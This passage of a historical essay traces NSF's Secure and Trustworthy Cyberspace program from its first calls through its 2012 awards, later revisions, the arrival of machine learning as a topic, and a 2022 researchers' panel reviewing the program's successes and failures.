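The first SaTC call came out a month or two before the plan and does not mention it, but it has close equivalents of all four of the plan's themes. NSF asked for ways to design security into components, raise attackers' costs through "diversity and change", tailor systems to different requirements, and create better incentives. Designed-in security was not one of the three themes from 2010, so whoever wrote the call may have known the draft plan. NSF staff could have seen the draft, because the agency had joined the working group that wrote it, and Jahanian had expected the plan to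 come out by the end of May. However, building systems from trustworthy components had been one of NSF's aims since 2001.

In its September 2012 call, NSF cited the plan by name and described its program as "supportive" of it. NSF also restored Trustworthy Computing's goal of a science of security, which was missing from the first SaTC call. But the paragraphs describing research on computing systems, the perspective with the most funding, are the same in both calls, so for most applicants the plan changed the introduction but not the work NSF was asking for.

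### Why bring in other sciences?

In the first call, NSF justified the wider scope by saying that attacks exploit human behavior as well as technical weaknesses, so security needs expertise from the "human, statistical, mathematical, computational, and computer sciences". NSF also wanted new ideas to be put into practice. These aims match the partners quite well, with SBE covering the human sciences, MPS covering mathematics and statistics, and OCI covering practical use. NSF's fact sheet *Securing Our Nation's Cyberspace* makes the same case and adds economics.

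Jahanian had made a fuller argument to the subcommittees in May 2011. Attacks and defenses develop together, he said, so a system that is secure today may not be secure tomorrow. He attributed this partly to technical causes, such as constant updates and the spread of smartphones and cloud computing, and partly to people. Trustworthiness was "not purely a technology problem", because developers, buyers, operators and users all affect security and need incentives to look after it. People ignore or get around inconvenient protections, and attackers can trick them into giving away secrets. Attackers' motives had also changed, from vandalism to profit and then to politics and spying.

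This is a good argument for funding social science, but it doesn't explain the timing. NSF had made much the same argument about economic incentives in the first Cyber Trust call, in 2004, yet left CISE in sole charge for another seven years. Jahanian did not announce a joint program either. He described the security research in Engineering, MPS and OCI as related work outside Trustworthy Computing. He came closest when discussing a bill from the previous Congress that would have added usability and social and behavioral factors to the research areas the law encouraged. He said this was consistent with the path NSF was already following.

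Changes across NSF may partly explain the timing. In its budget request for fiscal year 2013, NSF made SaTC one of seven priorities in "OneNSF", a framework for working across its internal boundaries. Others dealt with smart manufacturing, scientific computing and sustainability, and several of them also combined money from different directorates. Combining security programs would have been easier for an agency that was already doing this in other fields. But NSF published the request in February 2012, after SaTC had started, so it could have added the OneNSF label to an existing program.

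NSF's later statements about the strategic plan call for the same caution. In its February 2012 request, NSF presented SaTC as a way to align its security spending with the plan, and the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2012) repeated that description in a hearing paper. By 2013, NSF was saying that even the first year's awards supported the plan's four goals, although it had invited proposals for those awards before the plan came out.

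Federal planning probably had its clearest effect on the transition to practice perspective. Its name nearly matches one of the plan's four goals, and the 2009 review had already recommended faster adoption of research. Even here, NSF and the federal planners influenced each other. NSF had provided access to academic researchers for the 2009 review, and Jahanian co-chaired the federal subcommittee that coordinated computing research. He also told Congress that NSF preferred to let the best ideas surface instead of following a "prescriptive research agenda". There is weaker evidence that federal planning affected the choice of partners. SBE suits the theme of incentives, but neither call explains who proposed the partnership, or why Engineering, which was already paying for related work, joined a year after MPS.

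## What did SaTC support before machine learning became a main subject?

In its first years, SaTC mainly funded research on building secure computer systems. It also supported some work on the economics and psychology of security, and a few projects that turned earlier research into working tools. NSF did not name machine learning as a research topic in a SaTC call until 2016.

### What each perspective asked for

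Under the trustworthy computing systems perspective, NSF invited research ranging from theory to experiments, including work on cryptography, programming languages, software tools and ways to evaluate them. It was particularly interested in designing security and privacy into systems from the start. It also wanted ways to make attacks take more work by making systems more varied and changeable. An attacker who finds a flaw in one of a company's computers can use it on all the others if they run identical software, but has to repeat some of the work for each machine if they differ. Because this variety also makes the computers harder for the company's own staff to manage, NSF asked for methods that kept systems manageable.

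NSF also wanted research on goals that conflict, such as accountability and privacy. A system that records everything its users do makes abuse easy to trace, but also exposes people who did nothing wrong.

The social, behavioral and economic (SBE) perspective covered individuals, groups, organizations, markets and societies. NSF especially welcomed designs for incentives, markets or institutions that would make attacks rarer or less harmful. Marzullo's examples of what SBE was looking for included insurance against cyberattacks and international norms on how countries respond to attacks. An insurer that charges well-protected companies less gives companies a reason to buy protection they might otherwise skip.

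SBE wanted social scientists to do more than advise engineering projects. From the first call on, reviewers considered whether a proposal would contribute to basic social science as well as use it, and whether its findings would apply to more than one security setting. In its call for fiscal year 2013, NSF required projects with social science as their main perspective to contribute by offering a new theory that would hold in a variety of fields, establishing the conditions under which an existing theory holds, or improving a research method.

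Suppose a psychologist tests a new warning about dangerous email attachments. If the only result is a better warning, the project applies psychology without adding to it, and NSF would have suggested the computing systems perspective. If the experiment shows when people stop noticing warnings of any kind, it also adds to psychology. The project also had to help make cyberspace more secure, so applicants had to meet the standards of two fields. This was a demanding requirement for a line of research that NSF called "nascent", and NSF offered to fund workshops to help it develop.

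Transition to practice funded prototypes, testing and trial use. Grant holders had to release their software under an open source license. NSF strongly preferred tools that would directly benefit the networks and systems used for NSF-supported science. In the first call, it also favored five topics, including malware detection and software assurance, but a year later it dropped that list and encouraged partnerships with industry instead.

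NSF offered the cybersecurity education projects, worth up to $300,000 each, because research sometimes changes how people understand security so much that teaching has to change too. Applicants therefore had to build on research about security and about how students learn. They could define what a security graduate should know, recommend courses, build virtual laboratories, or develop competitions and games and test whether they worked. These grants paid for projects devoted entirely to education, whereas Cyber Trust had required a little education from every research project.

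### The awards of 2012

NSF announced the first awards on September 25, 2012. According to the press release, reproduced in *NSF Awards $50 million for Cybersecure Research Projects* (Hines, 2012), it awarded $50 million to more than 70 projects, in grants of about $100,000 to $10 million. Two months later, Marzullo counted 83 proposals making up 56 projects. The counts probably differ because universities working together can each submit a proposal for the same project, and because Marzullo included grants from outside the call, such as those for early-career faculty.

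By Marzullo's count, NSF funded 34 small projects and 28 medium ones. In its call, it had planned for up to 50 small and 12 medium, so the money went to larger teams than expected. The two Frontier projects together cost about $15 million, $5 million less than the maximum.

The larger of them, "Beyond Technical Security", received $10 million over five years to study the economics of online crime. Stefan Savage of the University of California, San Diego led it with Vern Paxson of the International Computer Science Institute and Damon McCoy of George Mason University. The first two institutions had also run Cyber Trust's center on Internet worms.

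The researchers wanted to know how the motives and dealings of attackers, defenders and users shape the threats people face. Most online attackers want money, and they rely on services and expertise that they trade in underground markets. These markets can have weak points that researchers would miss if they studied only the technology. For example, if many spammers depend on the same few companies to process payments, cutting off those companies could disrupt spam more than blocking any one spammer's messages.

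The plan had four parts:

- measure a range of online criminal activities in depth;
- map the attackers who prey on social networks, and how unsafe behavior spreads among users;
- study how criminals form and maintain working relationships;
- measure how well existing security measures work, both overall and for individual users.

NSF had argued since 2004 that incentives matter in security. This project was meant to supply data so that companies and governments could judge what they were getting for their security spending.

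Salil Vadhan of Harvard University led the other Frontier project, "Privacy Tools for Sharing Research Data", which received nearly $5 million over four years. It dealt with a common problem in research on people. Other scientists need the data to check and extend a study, but sharing it can expose the participants. Deleting names is often not enough, because a birth date and postal code together may still identify someone.

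Vadhan's team included specialists in mathematics, statistics, government, technology and law. They planned first to refine the definitions and measures of both privacy and usefulness, since deleting everything in a dataset would protect privacy but leave nothing to use. They would then design technical, legal and policy tools and try them out in Harvard's Dataverse Network, where the tools would have users from the start. Dataverse was an open-source repository that, according to NSF, had the world's largest catalogue of science datasets.

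These descriptions come from the press release, so they show what NSF thought it was funding, not what the projects found. Jahanian described the two projects as "at the scale and complexity of research centers", which supports the view that Frontier projects took over from the Cyber Trust centers. The Harvard project fitted the call rather loosely, because NSF had asked for projects involving several institutions but named only Harvard in the announcement. In its 2013 call, NSF made collaboration between institutions one of several ways to qualify.

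Marzullo's list of the medium awards gives an idea of the smaller projects. Four of them, from different perspectives, were:

- "Towards a Formally Verified Web Browser", at the University of California, San Diego (computing systems);
- a study of the role of distrust in unauthorized online activities, at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln (social science);
- "Utility for Private Data Sharing in Social Science", at Penn State (computing systems with social science);
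- a project to detect and analyze large Internet outages, also at San Diego (transition to practice).

Of the 28 medium projects, 20 were coded for computing systems alone, two for social science alone, two for transition to practice, and one for another CISE program. The other three combined computing systems with social science, and all three put computing first. Social science was therefore part of five medium projects and led only two. It was more prominent in the Frontier projects, which several directorates helped to fund.

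The 28 awards went to 21 universities, seven of which received two each. University of California campuses received eight of the awards. The list gives only one university per project, so it leaves out any partners.

### Changes up to 2015

NSF revised the SaTC call every year. The main changes concerned the size of the largest projects, the support for putting research into use, and hardware.

| Call | Anticipated funding | Expected awards | Largest project | Transition to practice |
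|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF 12-596 | $74.5 million (FY2013) | 70 | $10 million | a perspective, with an optional supplement for other projects |
| NSF 13-578 | $74.5 million (FY2014) | 73 | $10 million | optional supplement only |
| NSF 14-599 | $71.9 million (FY2015) | 77 | $3 million | optional supplement only |
| NSF 15-575 | $68.3 million (FY2016) | 85 | $3 million | a perspective only |

The anticipated funding fell by 8% over these calls while the number of expected awards rose by 21%. The average available per award dropped from about $1.06 million to $800,000, partly because NSF replaced Frontier projects with "large" ones in 2014. One advantage of the new class was that social scientists could propose a project on social science alone, without the computing or transition component that a Frontier project had always required.

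In 2013 NSF dropped transition to practice as a perspective and kept only the supplement for new research projects. The program therefore no longer funded teams that had finished their research and only needed money to deploy it. In 2015 NSF restored the perspective, only for existing research, and ended the supplement. Applicants now had to identify an organization that would be the first to use their tool.

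In 2015, NSF also relaxed the open source rule for these projects, allowing grant holders to keep their code closed if they made a strong case for it. NSF did not explain the change, but it was encouraging collaboration with industry and with the university offices that license inventions, and a company may hesitate to invest in a product that its competitors can copy. In its latest call, NSF removed transition to practice as a category.

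The work on hardware began in December 2013, when NSF and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry research consortium, issued a separate call named Secure, Trustworthy, Assured and Resilient Semiconductors and Systems, or STARSS (NSF, *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace*, 2013). In 2014, NSF made STARSS a perspective within SaTC for small projects.

Hundreds of engineers in different companies and countries may work on one chip, often using blocks of circuitry bought from others. Manufacturers test whether the chip does what it should, but those tests give little assurance that it does nothing else. Someone may have added a hidden circuit, known as a hardware Trojan, that gives an outsider control. A chip can also leak secrets through a side channel, such as how much power it uses while handling an encryption key. NSF and its partner wanted methods to address these dangers early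 in the design, when they expected fixes to be cheaper and more effective.

Applicants had to let NSF share their proposals and reviews with the consortium. NSF then paid its part of a project through a grant, and the consortium paid the rest under a contract.

In 2013 NSF also expanded the computing systems perspective to include the security of cyber-physical systems, in which computers control equipment such as power grids and medical devices. In 2015 it added the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with network connections.

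### When machine learning arrived

The calls largely support the idea that machine learning became a main subject later. NSF did not mention machine learning in the program descriptions of the first four SaTC calls. In 2014, NSF wanted to train scientists in "computational and data science approaches to cybersecurity", and in 2015 it listed "data science" among 24 topics that applicants could choose from to help NSF find suitable reviewers.

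In its 2016 call, NSF listed machine learning as one of several methods for detecting harmful behavior, which made it a tool for defenders rather than a system that needed protection. Using a learned filter to catch spam, for example, is different research from studying how a spammer might fool the filter or corrupt the examples it learns from. NSF also asked for ways to detect attacks on "datasets" and "algorithms", which could cover the second kind of research, but it did not mention learning systems there.

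In 2017 NSF left machine learning out of its list of core research topics, although it kept data science and the detection of attacks on datasets and algorithms. Researchers could still apply to study the security of machine learning. NSF also brought back Frontier projects, with budgets of $5 million to $10 million.

The 2012 awards also suggest that NSF did not yet treat machine learning as a main subject. Marzullo sorted them into 16 topics, including medical devices, censorship evasion and biometrics, but not machine learning. Machine learning is also missing from the titles of the medium and Frontier projects. But a title usually gives a project's subject, not its methods, and someone working on biometrics or intrusion detection could well have used machine learning. There is therefore good evidence of when NSF began to treat machine learning as a subject, but only weak evidence of when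 its grant holders began to use it.

For the same reason, the calls do not show whether the Cyber Trust centers funded early work on attacks against learning systems. A center with five years of funding could take up questions that no call had mentioned. Such work would mean that NSF-funded research on the subject started years earlier, but it would not change when NSF began asking for it.

Patrick McDaniel of Penn State received a SaTC award in 2012 to analyze smartphone apps. In 2018 he won a five-year, $9.98 million Frontier grant to lead the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. NSF made the center the lead project in a $78.2 million group of more than 225 new SaTC projects, according to R&D World's *NSF Announces $78.2 Million to Support Frontiers of Cybersecurity, Privacy Research* (2018).

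### What researchers thought of the results

The anniversary panel that Landwehr and colleagues transcribed took place in June 2022, at a meeting of SaTC grant holders. The panelists were hardly neutral, since Landwehr, who had run the first program, chose five prominent researchers and asked each to assess their own specialty. One of them, Apu Kapadia of Indiana University, had led a medium project from the 2012 awards.

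Tadayoshi Kohno of the University of Washington said that millions of cars and countless medical devices were more secure because of research that NSF had paid for. As an example, he described a study he and Savage began in about 2008 on two cars. They phoned a car's built-in modem and played tones that exploited a flaw to get past its authentication. More tones exploited a second flaw and let them run their own code, which allowed them to control the engine and brakes from anywhere in the world. Others had already written about car security, but Kohno said the industry acted only after an attack on real cars.

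He also said he could not recall anyone maliciously attacking a car or a wireless medical device. The benefit of the research therefore comes from making attacks harder, and the attacks affected are impossible to count. The car study began before SaTC existed, and Kohno's work on an implanted defibrillator dates from 2006, so any credit NSF deserves for starting this research belongs to the older programs.

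Kapadia thanked NSF for including human-centered security in SaTC from the beginning. He said computer scientists had become much better at using the methods of social science, and that the results sometimes surprised them. In one study by his own group, people who saw a warning that a photo might infringe on someone's privacy were more likely to share it. His account is some evidence that the partnership with SBE improved the research, though he is a computer scientist, not one of the social scientists SaTC was trying to attract.

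The panel also named successes that owed less to NSF. Laurie Williams mentioned Microsoft's change of direction and the arrival of cloud computing. Trent Jaeger said companies had adopted stricter access controls, first developed for the military, in products such as Android. The panelists were reviewing their fields more than NSF's grants and seldom traced an achievement to a particular award.

They also described failures. Williams regretted that nobody could yet measure security reliably, and estimated that the main US database of software vulnerabilities included about 5% of them. The measurement failure counts against the program more directly than the others, because NSF had been asking for measurable assurance since 2001. Michael Reiter, who chaired the panel, called the field's inability to enforce "least privilege", the principle that each part of a system should have only the access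 it needs, a categorical failure. Kapadia said that even computer scientists still found it hard to set up secure email.

Gene Tsudik of the University of California, Irvine said the most about wasted effort. He called wireless sensor networks and certain mobile networks "mythical creatures, like unicorns" that many researchers, including him, had written about but nobody had seen. He also favored abandoning research on provable obfuscation, which aims to hide how a program works. NSF had invited research on sensor networks and program obfuscation as late as 2016, so if Tsudik is right, SaTC encouraged some of the waste.

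Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. Tsudik counted it among the main advances of the past 20 years but thought researchers should stop trying to make it practical. Criticism like this deserves more weight than the panel's praise, since the panelists had little to gain from criticizing, and Tsudik admitted wasting much of his own time on another topic, managing encryption keys for groups.

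Tsudik ended his talk by saying that security research was suffering from "two viruses", machine learning and blockchains. He had promised the audience provocations, and he offered no evidence for this one. His biography in the transcript lists both among the subjects that do not interest him. Still, the remark suggests that by 2022 machine learning had become common enough in security research to annoy people who worked on other things. NSF did not share his view, and its call two and a half years later made "cybersecurity and artificial intelligence" one of SaTC's five broad topics.
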